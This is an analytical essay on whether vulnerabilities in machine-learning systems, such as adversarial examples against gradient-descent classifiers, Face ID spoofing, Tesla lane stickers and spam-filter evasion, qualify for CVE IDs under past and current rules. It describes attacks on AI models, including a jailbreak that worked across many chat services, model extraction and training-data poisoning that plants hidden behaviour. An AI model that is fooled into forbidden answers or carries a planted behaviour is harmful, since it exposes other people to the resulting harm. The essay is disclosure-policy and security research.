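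The analysts could give up their claim about what the flaw is and still argue that a CVE ID for it would be useless. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), in force during their discussion, support this to some extent. Under the rules, CVE IDs are meant to help people communicate about a vulnerability, and a CNA should not assign one that would fail to do so. People who want to discuss the flaw in gradient descent can already call it VU#425163. A CVE ID would mostly add things that happen automatically, such as scans, deadlines and compliance reports, and these would not work for this flaw.

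MD5 had no patch either, but an organisation could find where it used MD5, switch to a stronger algorithm and close the item. It could not do the same for classifiers, because other learning methods share the flaw. This difference between the two existed in 2020 and still exists, though it could change.

The premise is weaker for individual products, because defence in depth can be an ordinary repair for a vendor. Microsoft fixed Windows Hello by adding a colour-camera check in a normal update, although the algorithm has no fix.

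Participants in the 2022 workshop worried about the same problem. Musser and colleagues wrote that patching an AI model may require expensive retraining, make it worse at its ordinary work, or be impossible. They expected developers to keep more systems running with known vulnerabilities and to rely more on reducing the damage. The participants nevertheless thought the existing processes, including CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure, were probably broad enough for many kinds of AI vulnerability, and saw too little difference from ordinary software to justify separate ones.

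The participants did not agree on what to do about flaws that nobody can patch. One argued for more secrecy, because publishing such a flaw helps attackers without giving defenders a patch to install. Another argued that users need to know about the flaw to protect themselves, and that the usual period of secrecy serves little purpose when no patch is coming. A public identifier makes more sense under the second view. For VU#425163, the argument for secrecy came too late, since researchers had been publishing attacks for years.

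The workshop is not independent support for either side of the 2020 discussion. Spring was one of the organisers and contributed to the report, which presents majority views that individual contributors did not necessarily share. The report also does not consider whether an algorithm should have its own ID. However, it defines an "AI vulnerability" as a vulnerability in an AI *system*, which includes the sensors, software and rules around the model. This suggests that the participants would have looked for vulnerabilities in the whole system.

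### What the 2020 rules implied

Spring and colleagues also set the analysts' doubts aside and went through version 3.0 of the rules as if CERT/CC were about to assign the ID. At that time the CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most such decisions to the CNAs, with three pieces of guidance. First, if a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that, which was no help with an algorithm that has no owner. Second, a CNA *should* consider an issue a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy. Third, a CNA *may* do so if a report described a flaw with a negative impact.

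Spring and colleagues suggested that the policy attackers violate could be the error rate a user is willing to accept. Suppose a company accepts a spam filter that misses one spam message in a thousand. An attacker who finds a message that gets through can send it to everyone and push the error rate far above what the company accepted. This is a good suggestion, but the accepted rate applies to the company's filter. Gradient descent has no acceptable error rate of its own, and the rule was about the policy "of a product". To show a negative impact, they argued that some of the systems trained by gradient descent would likely suffer one.

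The next step was to decide how many IDs to assign. The CVE Program normally assigns separate IDs to vulnerabilities that are independently fixable, meaning that someone can fix one without fixing the other. The program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability. For example, buffer overflows in two web browsers get two IDs because fixing one browser doesn't fix the other.

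Products that inherit a flaw from something they use are an exception. If a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product, the number of IDs depends on whether a secure way of using it exists:

- If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation gets its own ID.
- If there is no secure way, all of them share one ID.
- If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate IDs.

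The program's explanation of "product" in this rule included standards and protocols. The Bluetooth flaw and CVE-2014-3566, a flaw in an old protocol for encrypting web traffic, each have a shared ID. According to Spring and colleagues, one advantage of a shared ID is that it shows that the body that designed the protocol has to act.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, is an example of a flaw with a secure way around it. A computer stores most fractions only approximately, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 typically gives a result very slightly different from 0.3. A program that assumes exact results can go wrong, sometimes in ways an attacker can use. CVE-2006-6499, for example, is a memory error in the Firefox browser that involves floating-point precision. But programmers know how to handle these approximations safely, and a published standard for secure programming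 in C includes recommendations about them. CVE IDs therefore go to products that misuse floating-point arithmetic, not to the arithmetic itself.

Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they grouped it with the protocols and MD5 and concluded that its flaw should have one CVE ID for everybody. They found that the flaw also met the remaining rules, because it was already public, had no CVE ID yet, and fell within CERT/CC's role as a coordinator, and because anyone could use the algorithm. They wrote that VU#425163 seemed to deserve an ID under the rules.

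This conclusion is a little stronger than the rules warrant. The only firm "must" in the rules it relies on concerned how many IDs to assign, and it applied only after the CNA had decided that there was a vulnerability. That decision depended on a "should" about a product's security policy and a "may" about negative impact. Another "may" covered assigning IDs for products that the CNA did not own. Spring and colleagues also wrote that CNAs had to consider only the listed rules, whereas the CVE Program had written "should". On a fair reading, version 3.0 allowed CERT/CC to give gradient descent an ID but did not require it to.

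They also did not get to the rules on the contents of a CVE entry, which had to name an affected product and its affected or fixed versions. Gradient descent has variants but no versions, and the flaw will not be fixed in a future one, so CERT/CC would have had trouble completing an entry.

### The same steps under the 2026 rules

Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026, but most of the changes relevant here came in with version 4.0 in August 2024.

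| Step | Version 3.0 (2020) | Version 4.2.0 (2026) | Does the 2020 reasoning hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that it is a vulnerability | No strict definition | An exploitable weakness "in a Product", or a way to violate a security policy | Only if an algorithm can be a Product |
| Lack of a fix | Not among the reasons to refuse | Explicitly no reason to refuse (4.2.7) | Yes, more clearly than before |
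| Machine learning as a reason to refuse | Not mentioned | Not allowed as the sole reason (4.2.3) | Yes, more clearly than before |
| Number of IDs | One if there is no secure way to use the thing | The same (4.2.14) | Doubtful |
| Cases that remain unclear | CNA's discretion | Lean towards assigning an ID (4.4.3) | Yes, more clearly than before |
| Content of the record | Name and versions of an affected product | At least one Product that is or may be affected (5.1.3 and 5.1.4) | Spring and colleagues did not consider it |

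The biggest change is in the definition of a vulnerability. In 2020 a CNA could call almost anything a vulnerability if it had a reason. The current definition refers to weaknesses "in a Product", which separates weaknesses from vulnerabilities much as the analysts did. Gradient descent by itself looks like something that *leads* to weaknesses in products. But a CNA that wanted to assign the ID could rely on the half of the definition about security policies, which does not mention a product.

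Rule 4.1.13 makes it difficult to exclude algorithms altogether. It allows CNAs to treat changes over time as new vulnerabilities, and it cites the MD5 record as an example. That record would have survived anyway, because new rules do not apply to old records, but the program would probably not use it as an example if it considered algorithms out of scope. The rule could also cover the stop sign case, where the change was that cars began to rely on classifiers.

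The same rule's second example is CVE-2020-5229, the record for Opencast, a video system for universities that stored its users' passwords with MD5. If every product using MD5 shared the algorithm's ID, Opencast would not have needed its own. Opencast's developers could fix the mistake by storing passwords another way, without anyone repairing MD5. So even for MD5, the main precedent for giving an algorithm an ID, the CVE list has a separate record for a product that misused the algorithm.

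The new rules largely defeat the argument from the lack of a fix. Under 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available, and no rule allows them to consider how a customer's patching policy will treat the ID. Under 4.2.3, they can neither refuse nor assign an ID merely because the technology is machine learning. The rules give more support to the exposure premise, because under 4.1.2 a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. This excludes the photo album and probably the biscuit sorter.

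The counting rule has the same three branches as before, and which one applies depends on whether a secure way of using gradient descent exists. Spring and colleagues considered whether anyone could *train* a secure model. If "secure" means that no slight change will ever fool the model, the answer is still no, even for the networks that come with a proof. But the rule is about *using* the functionality, and a bank can securely use a voice recogniser that people can fool if it also asks for a PIN after the recogniser identifies a caller.

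The difficulty with this reading is that any broken protocol is secure on a network with no attackers, so if every harmless use counted, no flaw would ever qualify for a shared ID. The rule makes sense only if it means a secure way of doing the technology's intended job. Bluetooth encryption is meant to keep a connection private, and the flawed specification could not be relied on for that. Gradient descent has no single job. A bank that requires a PIN has a secure way to use it, but a malware scanner that relies on one classifier may not.

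A CNA faced with this mixture would either decide that a secure way exists or be uncertain, and in both cases it would assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation. The ordinary test of independent fixes also supports separate IDs, because a company that makes its own classifier more robust does not fix anyone else's. Spring and colleagues' finding that there should be a single ID was reasonable on the evidence they had, but it no longer looks like the best reading of the rule.

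However, under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should now err on the side of assigning an ID. According to the CVE Program, this lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, which is very close to the benefit that Spring and colleagues hoped for. CERT/CC's position in 2020 is a good example of an unclear case, since the rules seemed to favour an ID but its analysts were inclined against one. The current rule would have required it to lean towards an ID. The rule would not bind a CNA that had no doubts, such as one that had firmly decided gradient descent is not a Product.

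The CVE record would still be a problem. It must identify at least one Product that is or might be affected, using information such as supplier and product names, versions and dates. This is looser than the 2020 rule, which required versions. A CNA could perhaps enter "stochastic gradient descent" as the product and omit the supplier, but scanners would have nothing to match it with. The CNA could instead name a real product that contains a classifier, but then it would need evidence that somebody can exploit that product. CERT/CC could not take that evidence from VU#425163, which names no vendors. A CNA that had evidence about a real product would have a good reason to give that product its own ID.

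The analysts were therefore probably right that the flaw in gradient descent belongs in CWE, although the lack of a fix is no longer an acceptable reason. A vendor cannot use their argument to defend its own product. Suppose a researcher shows that a few stickers make a particular model of car read a stop sign as a speed limit. The car has a manufacturer, the model can be named in the record, strangers can reach the sign, and the lack of a complete fix does not matter. The manufacturer could not dismiss the report as a known weakness of gradient descent, but it could still argue that misreading a sign does not violate any security policy.

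## When fooling one product counts as a vulnerability

A carmaker's claim that a misread stop sign violates no security policy is about its own car, so nobody can check it by studying gradient descent. A flaw shared by a whole class of products can lead to a case, meaning a reported and exploitable flaw in a named product, in only some of those products. Under the current CVE rules, whether fooling a particular product counts as a vulnerability depends mostly on three tests.

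### Three rules that can exclude an attack

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count a condition as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The CVE Program gives three examples of impact: an attacker gains access, a target becomes less available, or there is "another violation of security policy". A wrong label is none of these by itself, so a CNA has to find out what the product does with the label.

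Under Rule 4.1.4, CNAs should not normally count physical attacks as vulnerabilities either. Someone who can carry a device away and open it has many ways to defeat it, and most vendors never promised to prevent that. But if a product has "a specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" that defends against the attack, such as deleting the user's data after several failed logins, the CNA should treat a way around that defence as a vulnerability. Fooling the same face recogniser could therefore count as a vulnerability in a phone whose maker promised to keep strangers out, but not in a toy that uses it only to greet its owner.

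Rule 4.1.6 causes the most trouble for machine learning. Under it, CNAs should not normally count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Virus scanners and spam filters are detection techniques. Exploit mitigations leave a flaw in place but make it harder to use. For example, an operating system can load a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so that an attacker with a buffer overflow doesn't know which address to target. People expect some attacks to get past such defences. Without this rule, every new virus that a scanner missed could count as a vulnerability in the scanner.

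The rule has had this form only since version 4.2.0, of August 2026. In version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024, rule 4.1.7 excluded only "detection bypass attacks". Its one example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". The CVE Program kept this wording in version 4.1.0, of May 2025.

The new text changes the substance of the rule, although the program's revision history describes it as a clarification. The rule now covers exploit mitigations as well as detection, and it applies only to techniques that are inherently imperfect. The exceptions have changed even more. Suppose an antivirus company advertises that its scanner catches a particular virus, and the scanner misses it. Under the old wording, the company's claim was enough to make the miss a possible vulnerability. Under the new wording, a CNA would look for a fault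 in the scanner itself. The program no longer lists the company's claim as an exception, but a CNA could still rely on it because the words "for example" show that the list is incomplete.

The first of the new exceptions is for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A scanner that judged files only by their names would qualify, since anyone can rename a file. It is less clear whether an ordinary image classifier qualifies. The undefended network on RobustBench mislabels practically every attacked picture, which suggests that a scanner built the same way would be useless against a determined attacker. But the test gives the attacker full knowledge of the network, which few real attackers have, and a filter that stops everyone who makes no special effort to evade it is still useful. The CVE Program does not specify how ineffective a technique must be to qualify.

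The second exception is for "a specific Vulnerability in an implementation of the technique". Cisco's flaw in Snort, a traffic inspector, is a good example. One module mishandled one protocol and let harmful traffic through, so Cisco could identify that module and repair it. A trained model usually has no comparable part to repair, because the error comes from thousands or billions of parameters acting together. This exception therefore fits the code around a model much better than the model itself. It is also slightly circular, because the CNA has to use some other rule to decide that the specific flaw is a vulnerability.

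### When the security promise is a percentage

Two of the three rules depend on what a product is supposed to prevent. Products that use machine learning often come with a promise about their failure rate, and it isn't obvious when an attack violates that promise.

Apple's face recognition system, Face ID, has one of the clearest examples. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone by looking at it is below 1 in 1,000,000. After five failed attempts, the phone requires a passcode. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and Apple recommends a passcode to anyone concerned about this. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* gave the chance for the iPhone X as "approximately" 1 in 1,000,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a fingerprint.

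If a stranger had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a particular phone, and a million strangers each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Finding one such stranger therefore doesn't show that Apple broke its promise. Neither does finding a twin who can unlock the phone, because Apple warned about twins.

If the promise covers only ordinary use, no attack can break it, because an attacker with a mask is not a random person. That reading suits a photo album but is absurd for a lock, which is meant to stop people who try to get in. If the promise instead rules out any error that an attacker can find, then every product with a classifier breaks it from the day it goes on sale.

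A four-digit PIN suggests a better reading. A thief with five guesses at a random PIN has a chance of 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000, and nobody would call the lock vulnerable because one thief guessed correctly. But suppose a researcher finds that the lock responds slightly more slowly when a digit is right, so anyone who knows this can work out the PIN almost every time. Security people would call that a vulnerability because it is a repeatable way to do much better than guessing, even though the promised 1 in 2,000 is still correct for someone who only guesses.

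The same comparison works for a classifier if it uses the right measure. Spring and colleagues compared a spam filter's overall error rate with the rate its user accepts, but the overall rate depends on how many messages the attacker sends. Suppose a filter receives a million spam messages a day and misses 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 get through. An attacker then finds a way to write messages so that half of them get past the filter.

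| Messages the attacker sends | Attacker's messages that get through | Filter's overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.105% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.59% |

An attacker who sends 100 messages hardly changes the overall rate, while one who sends 10,000 raises it sixfold. The filter has the same flaw in both cases. The method's success rate is a more stable measure because it stays at 50%, or 500 times the accepted rate, however often the attacker uses the method.

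On this account, an attacker has broken a statistical promise if the promise covers deliberate attacks, others can repeat the method, and the method succeeds far more often than the promise allows. Each condition is open to argument. Vendors seldom specify which attackers their figures cover or how much effort an attack may take, and "far more often" has no agreed meaning. The CVE Program lists violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy or claim" among the matters CNAs must use judgement on.

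Even a broken promise does not always count as a vulnerability. The spam filter relies on inherently imperfect detection, so under rule 4.1.6 a CNA should normally reject the report even if the method works half the time. Statistical promises matter more for products that use recognition to control access.

### Apple's Face ID

In 2019 Wish Wu, a researcher at Ant-Financial Light-Year Security Lab, reported that a three-dimensional model of the owner's face might unlock an iPhone. Apple treated this as a vulnerability and listed it in *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) as CVE-2019-8760, affecting the iPhone X and later models. Apple did not publish how often the model worked.

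Apple fixed the flaw "by improving Face ID machine learning models". Unlike Microsoft with Windows Hello, Apple changed the recogniser itself, which shows that a vendor can patch a trained model. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) gives the flaw a score of 6.8 (medium) and lists it under CWE-287, for authentication problems, so it isn't among the few records under CWE-1039.

Two years later Apple published a second flaw, CVE-2021-30863, with almost the same description. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-30863 Detail*, Apple fixed it in iOS 15 by improving the anti-spoofing models, the networks meant to recognise fakes. iMore's *Apple says it has improved Face ID security* reproduces Apple's credit, again to Wu. The first repair may have left a gap, or Wu may have built a better 3D model. If an incomplete fix was the cause, current rule 4.2.8 would allow either a new CVE ID or the old one.

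It may be normal for a recogniser to get a second vulnerability ID, though for an ordinary bug this would suggest that the first patch had failed. Retraining lowers the success rate of known fakes, but somebody may later make one that works again. An owner who reads that the flaw "is fixed" in iOS 13 should take it to mean that Face ID resists the kind of fake Apple had seen by then.

Face ID easily passes the first two tests. Someone who unlocks another person's phone has gained access, so there is a security impact. The attack is physical, but Apple markets Face ID as a security feature and describes it as "designed to protect against spoofing by masks or other techniques". That claim is specific and separate from the one-in-a-million figure, so a CNA can determine that there is a vulnerability without deciding what Apple promised with that figure.

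Rule 4.1.6, however, could exclude CVE-2019-8760 if read on its own, because networks that look for fake faces are a form of detection and are known to be imperfect. In practice, Rule 4.1.1 settles the matter. Under that rule, CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, and Apple made that determination for CVE-2019-8760.

If Apple had denied it, the CNA would have had to choose between the two rules, and there is a good reason to prefer the one about physical attacks. Face ID and Windows Hello decide who gets access to a device, so bypassing either one is itself a security impact. An attacker who gets a virus past a scanner, by contrast, still has to get someone to run it or find another flaw.

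### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint's Email Protection scores incoming messages to decide which are spam. A CVE record for it, CVE-2019-20634, was published in March 2020. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect the scores that the product wrote into email headers, use them to build a copy of its classifier, and learn from the copy how to write messages that scored better.

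*CVE-2019-20634* shows that MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the ID. The record had "n/a" for vendor, product and version, so the product's name appeared only in the description.

In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint acknowledged that every version of Email Protection was affected but described the effect as small, without accepting or rejecting the word "vulnerability". It wrote that the scores were used only to detect spam, not to block viruses or malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient, which the company said the technique could not copy. It rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

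Proofpoint did not list a patch. It recommended a setting that would stop the product from delivering messages to nonexistent addresses, since the replies to those messages could reveal scores. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

The CVE description combines two problems that the current rules would treat separately. One is that an attacker can write spam that the classifier misjudges. The CVE Program must have had something very close to this in mind when it wrote rule 4.1.6, and neither exception seems to apply. A classifier that most customers use alongside another engine, with new rules every five minutes, is hardly a fundamentally ineffective technique.

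The other problem is that the product revealed its scores to outsiders. Such a leak has a definite location in the product and an exact fix, so it could qualify as a specific vulnerability in the implementation. Proofpoint itself rated the problem as a slight loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, which is how one would score a leak.

Proofpoint could answer that the scores were never secret. Customers used the header to see how the filter had judged a message, and a feature that works as intended isn't obviously a flaw. Whether the header counts as a vulnerability would then depend on rule 4.1.3, which covers default settings. Under that rule, CNAs should count a default that leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, and may disregard one that is well documented and widely known. Proofpoint's advice to "modify spam policies" suggests that the product added the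 header unless a customer switched it off, but the company does not say how clearly it had warned customers that outsiders might see the scores.

A CNA handling the report today could reasonably assign an ID with a narrower description to the leak, but would have little basis for assigning one to the evasion. The new rules leave the existing record in place.

### Road stickers and Tesla's Autopilot

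Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (March 2019) reports three findings about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in the Model S. Two of them involve fooling a machine-learning model through a camera. The paper includes Tesla's reply to each finding, which makes it unusually good for comparison.

| Finding | Tesla's response | Likely result under the current rules |
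|---|---|---|
| After breaking into the Autopilot system, the team could steer the car with a gamepad | Referred to the "primary vulnerability" and said updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed it | Vulnerability |
| A picture on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers | Not "a safety or security issue" | Not a vulnerability, because there is no security impact |
| Stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane | Not "a real-world concern" | Disputed |

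Tesla used the word "vulnerability" only for the finding that involved breaking into a computer. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reported that a company spokesperson dismissed the other two as scenarios in which someone had artificially altered the car's surroundings. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reported that Tesla praised the team's effort but told them their report did not qualify for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. In the headline area of *FYI* (2019), The Register credited Tesla with fixing bugs, but the only repair mentioned in Tesla's published replies is for the break-in.

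CERT/CC took a different view in VU#425163, its note on gradient descent, writing that Autopilot "had a demonstrated vulnerability" on a closed course. CERT/CC added that other researchers had achieved similar results in January 2020 by projecting images, for example from a drone. Neither the note nor Keen Lab's report gives a CVE ID for the stickers.

Tesla argued that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the wheel or the brakes and should always be ready to do so. This is a serious argument, because a product can properly handle a fooled model by relying on another safeguard. In Tesla's account, the driver is that safeguard, as the PIN is for the bank.

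But a driver is a less reliable safeguard than a PIN. CyberScoop mentions a Tesla driver whom police arrested for allegedly falling asleep drunk at the wheel, and a fatal accident that US investigators blamed partly on inadequate controls in a Model S. If a user might prevent the harm, a flaw normally gets a lower severity score, but it is still a flaw. CNAs regularly assign IDs to flaws that attackers can exploit only if the victim opens a file or clicks a link. Under rule 4.1.2 the question is whether there is an impact, and an attacker who makes a car change lanes has caused one. Tesla could not make its argument about a car without a driver.

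Rule 4.1.4 gives Tesla a better defence, if putting stickers on a road counts as a physical attack. Tesla never claimed that Autopilot could withstand altered road markings, so the rule's exception would not apply, and a CNA should reject the report. Moving traffic cones or repainting lines can also mislead human drivers, and people don't generally call that a flaw in the car.

However, the CVE Program's own examples of physical attacks involve someone who has the device, such as theft, damage, or access to a processor or memory. The person with the stickers never touches the car, which takes them in through a camera much as a server takes in a malicious message through its network connection. The stickers also differ from moved cones, because a human driver would not have followed them into the oncoming lane. If the attack isn't physical in the rule's sense, the remaining question is whether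 it violates a policy, and it is hard to deny an implicit rule that strangers should not choose which lane a car drives in. Rule 4.1.6 does not help Tesla, since a lane recogniser is not meant to detect attacks.

Tesla's opinion would not be decisive. Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs should agree with a supplier that finds a vulnerability in its own product, but no rule requires them to agree when it finds none. When a flaw is already public and the appropriate CNA refuses to assign an ID or does not reply within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that oversees other CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign the ID. A CNA that remained unsure about the word "physical" should also lean towards assigning an ID. The report would therefore probably get an ID under the current rules, though a CNA could reasonably reject it as a physical attack.

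### A jailbreak that worked on several vendors' models

On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#667211 about two jailbreaks that got around the safety restrictions of many chat services. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) lists eight services for the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and seven of the eight for the second. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". CERT/CC describes the services as "vulnerable" in the note's title, but the page shows no CVE ID.

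DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was the only vendor to comment publicly in the note. It wrote that the report was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". It said the model had made up the system prompt and internal parameters in the reporter's example, so no real information had leaked. DeepSeek did not claim that its model had resisted the attack, and it promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC still marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's description lists it as affected.

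CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six vendors in the note: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. This does not match the section on solutions, where CERT/CC writes that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note gives no details of those changes, so it is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

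OpenAI had replied to an earlier note, from January 2025, about a jailbreak of its own models. In the statement that CERT/CC published, the company said it was constantly working to make its models "more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks", while keeping them useful. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI described a continuing effort rather than a fix in a specific version. In practice, both companies try to make jailbreaks rarer but do not publish a jailbreak rate.

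The first obstacle to a CVE ID is rule 4.1.2. CERT/CC says the jailbreaks let a user obtain instructions for things like weapons, phishing emails and malware, and are "of low severity on their own". The user does not gain access to anyone else's data, and the service keeps running. Any harm comes later and falls on other people. By contrast, an attacker could gain access to other people's credentials in the AiDex application by making its chatbot list them.

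The argument for an impact is that the jailbreaks violate the vendors' policies against such answers. However, the definition of a vulnerability refers to a *security* policy, and a rule about what a chatbot may discuss is not clearly one. MITRE's definition of CWE-1426 lists security, content and privacy policies separately. The argument would be much stronger if a vendor offered dangerous capabilities to approved customers and relied on refusals to keep everyone else from using them, because a jailbreak would then bypass an access control.

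Rule 4.1.6 is a second obstacle even if there is an impact. A model that refuses harmful requests has to detect them, and its developers know that it will miss some. The only plausible exception would apply if refusal training were fundamentally ineffective. The same words worked on eight services, which gives this some support, but the models refuse most plain requests for harmful material. The jailbreaks exposed a shared gap in a technique that otherwise has some effect, which seems to be what "inherently imperfect" means. The older wording, in force when CERT/CC published the note, would have given the same result because no vendor in the note claimed to detect these particular prompts.

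Under the current rules, the jailbreaks probably should not have CVE IDs. If a CNA disagreed, it would probably need to assign each service a separate ID under the counting rules, because one vendor's changes do not protect another's customers. The exclusion may not be permanent, because rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a "Vulnerability-like" issue.

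## Whether a trained model can be the vulnerable product

The chat services in CERT/CC's jailbreak note all rely on trained models. A trained model is a file, or set of files, holding a network's parameters after training. People call it a model object to distinguish it from the product around it. Unlike gradient descent, which has no owner or versions, a model object usually has a publisher, a name and a version number, which is most of what a CNA needs for a CVE record. An organisation can also look for the file on its computers and replace it.

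Spring and colleagues therefore repeated their thought experiment with models instead of algorithms. They considered a trained model "fairly clearly a product" that could have a CVE ID. But a model can be a named, versioned product without having a vulnerability, and a CVE ID for it would still have to be useful to someone.

### The T-shirt experiment

Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt that Xu and colleagues had designed, with a printed pattern that made object detectors (models that find and label things in a picture) overlook the person wearing it. The pattern worked against two popular detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Xu and colleagues did not specify exactly which copies they had attacked, but Spring and colleagues concluded that at least two publicly available versions were vulnerable. They gave this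 example the imaginary ID "CVE-tee".

The main benefit of CVE-tee would be specific advice. An ID for gradient descent could only come with general suggestions, such as changing the sensor or monitoring the system for strange inputs. CVE-tee concerns a known pattern and known detectors, so a factory that uses one of those detectors to spot intruders would have something to act on. It could make everyone on the site wear a uniform and have guards enforce the rule. It could also switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared pictures, because a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed shirt. (The infrared camera in Windows Hello did not stop a fake face, but it used near-infrared light, not body heat.)

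Both measures change the factory without changing the detector. This gives some support to the view that the vulnerability is in the application, but the factory's owner still needs to know which detectors miss the shirt.

One flawed model can also end up in many products. A company that needs a person detector may download one instead of training its own, so a security camera, a shop's visitor counter and a delivery robot may all contain the same model. If that model had an ID, all three vendors could check whether they use the model, just as one ID for the TensorFlow overflow covers every product that includes TensorFlow. Without an ID, whoever finds the flaw has to work out which products contain the model, and Spring and colleagues pointed out that no list of those products exists.

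The 2020 CVE rules had a provision for products that share a flaw because they share code. Spring and colleagues did not apply it to algorithms, since two programs can implement the same algorithm without sharing code. The provision suits identical copies of a model much better.

However, many copies are not identical. The developers of Faster R-CNN published it first in MATLAB and then in Python, and other people rebuilt it with several other tools. Separately trained models have different parameters, even if they share the same design and training photographs. Spring and colleagues thought these versions might be similar enough to share an ID, but expected tracking all of them and their derivatives to be hard. They also left open whether an ID might fit the training data or the training software better than the model.

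### What an ID for every model would cost

As far as Spring and colleagues knew in 2020, an attacker could fool any trained model whose defences they understood. If that were enough for a CVE ID, every new model would have an open one at release. They did not think this was necessarily bad, because it would make clear that using such models where security matters requires careful thought. But a warning that applies to every model does not help anyone choose between them, and a textbook could give the same warning.

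They estimated that there would be at most several hundred model IDs a year. That estimate is far too low now. Hugging Face, a public model repository, passed a million models in 2024. Giving IDs to one in ten of those models would add more records than the CVE Program published in the first eight and a half months of 2026. Most would also have a "critical" severity score, for the same reason as gradient descent.

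Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers who share a model might see a CVE ID as a black mark and keep the next one private, which would slow down everyone who builds on published work. Maintainers of open-source software have accepted CVE IDs for decades, but they can usually fix the faulty line of code, while a model's developer may have no line to change. The worry is therefore most convincing for flaws that nobody knows how to repair. Spring and colleagues were hopeful about the longer term, because medical device makers had gradually learned to work with security teams and OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months.

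CVE-tee would probably not qualify as a vulnerability under the current rules. A detector in a research library labels pictures, and a wrong label has no security impact until somebody relies on it. An intruder alarm built on the detector does have a security purpose, but its maker could cite rule 4.1.6, which normally excludes ways to evade detection that is inherently imperfect.

### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

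The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that, as a general rule, CVE IDs belong to frameworks and applications rather than models. In its view, a model is a static file that does nothing until a framework, meaning software such as TensorFlow, loads it and an application uses it, so the vulnerabilities are in that surrounding code.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone who wants to assign a CVE ID to a model:

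1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function, in a way that violates a security property? (Inference means computing an output from an input.)
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It argues that any model open to unlimited queries is susceptible to the same families of attack, so an ID would add nothing to what is already known about machine learning.

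| Attack | What the attacker does | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copies a model by sending it many queries | Unrestricted access and overly detailed outputs |
| Training-data leaks | Finds out whether a record was in the training data, or gets the model to repeat it | The system around the model |
| Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks | Makes the model give a wrong or forbidden answer | An application that does not detect or limit hostile queries |
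| Malicious model files | Hides code in a file, which runs when a program loads it | The framework or the file format |
| Deliberate poisoning | Plants a hidden behaviour during training | Possibly the model itself |

The main comparison is with blind SQL injection, in which a web page does not display the stolen data but the attacker can tell whether a query succeeded, for example from whether the page loads normally. Suppose a database contains a secret code of eight lower-case letters. The attacker adds a condition to the query, such as "the first letter comes after M", and checks the page. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, which is enough to identify one of 26 letters. Forty answers therefore reveal the whole code, which has more than 200 billion possible values.

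When an application lets a visitor run database queries they shouldn't, the fault lies in the application, because the database works correctly. NVIDIA sees attacks on models the same way, and the comparison works well for some of them. For example, Proofpoint's customers could stop the spam filter from leaking its scores without changing the model.

The argument that the vulnerability lies in the application rather than the model works less well for adversarial inputs. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is wrong. The application's developer also has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, because no known check reliably recognises altered pictures. The developer can limit the damage a fooled model does, which is a good reason to expect more from applications, but it does not show that the model worked properly.

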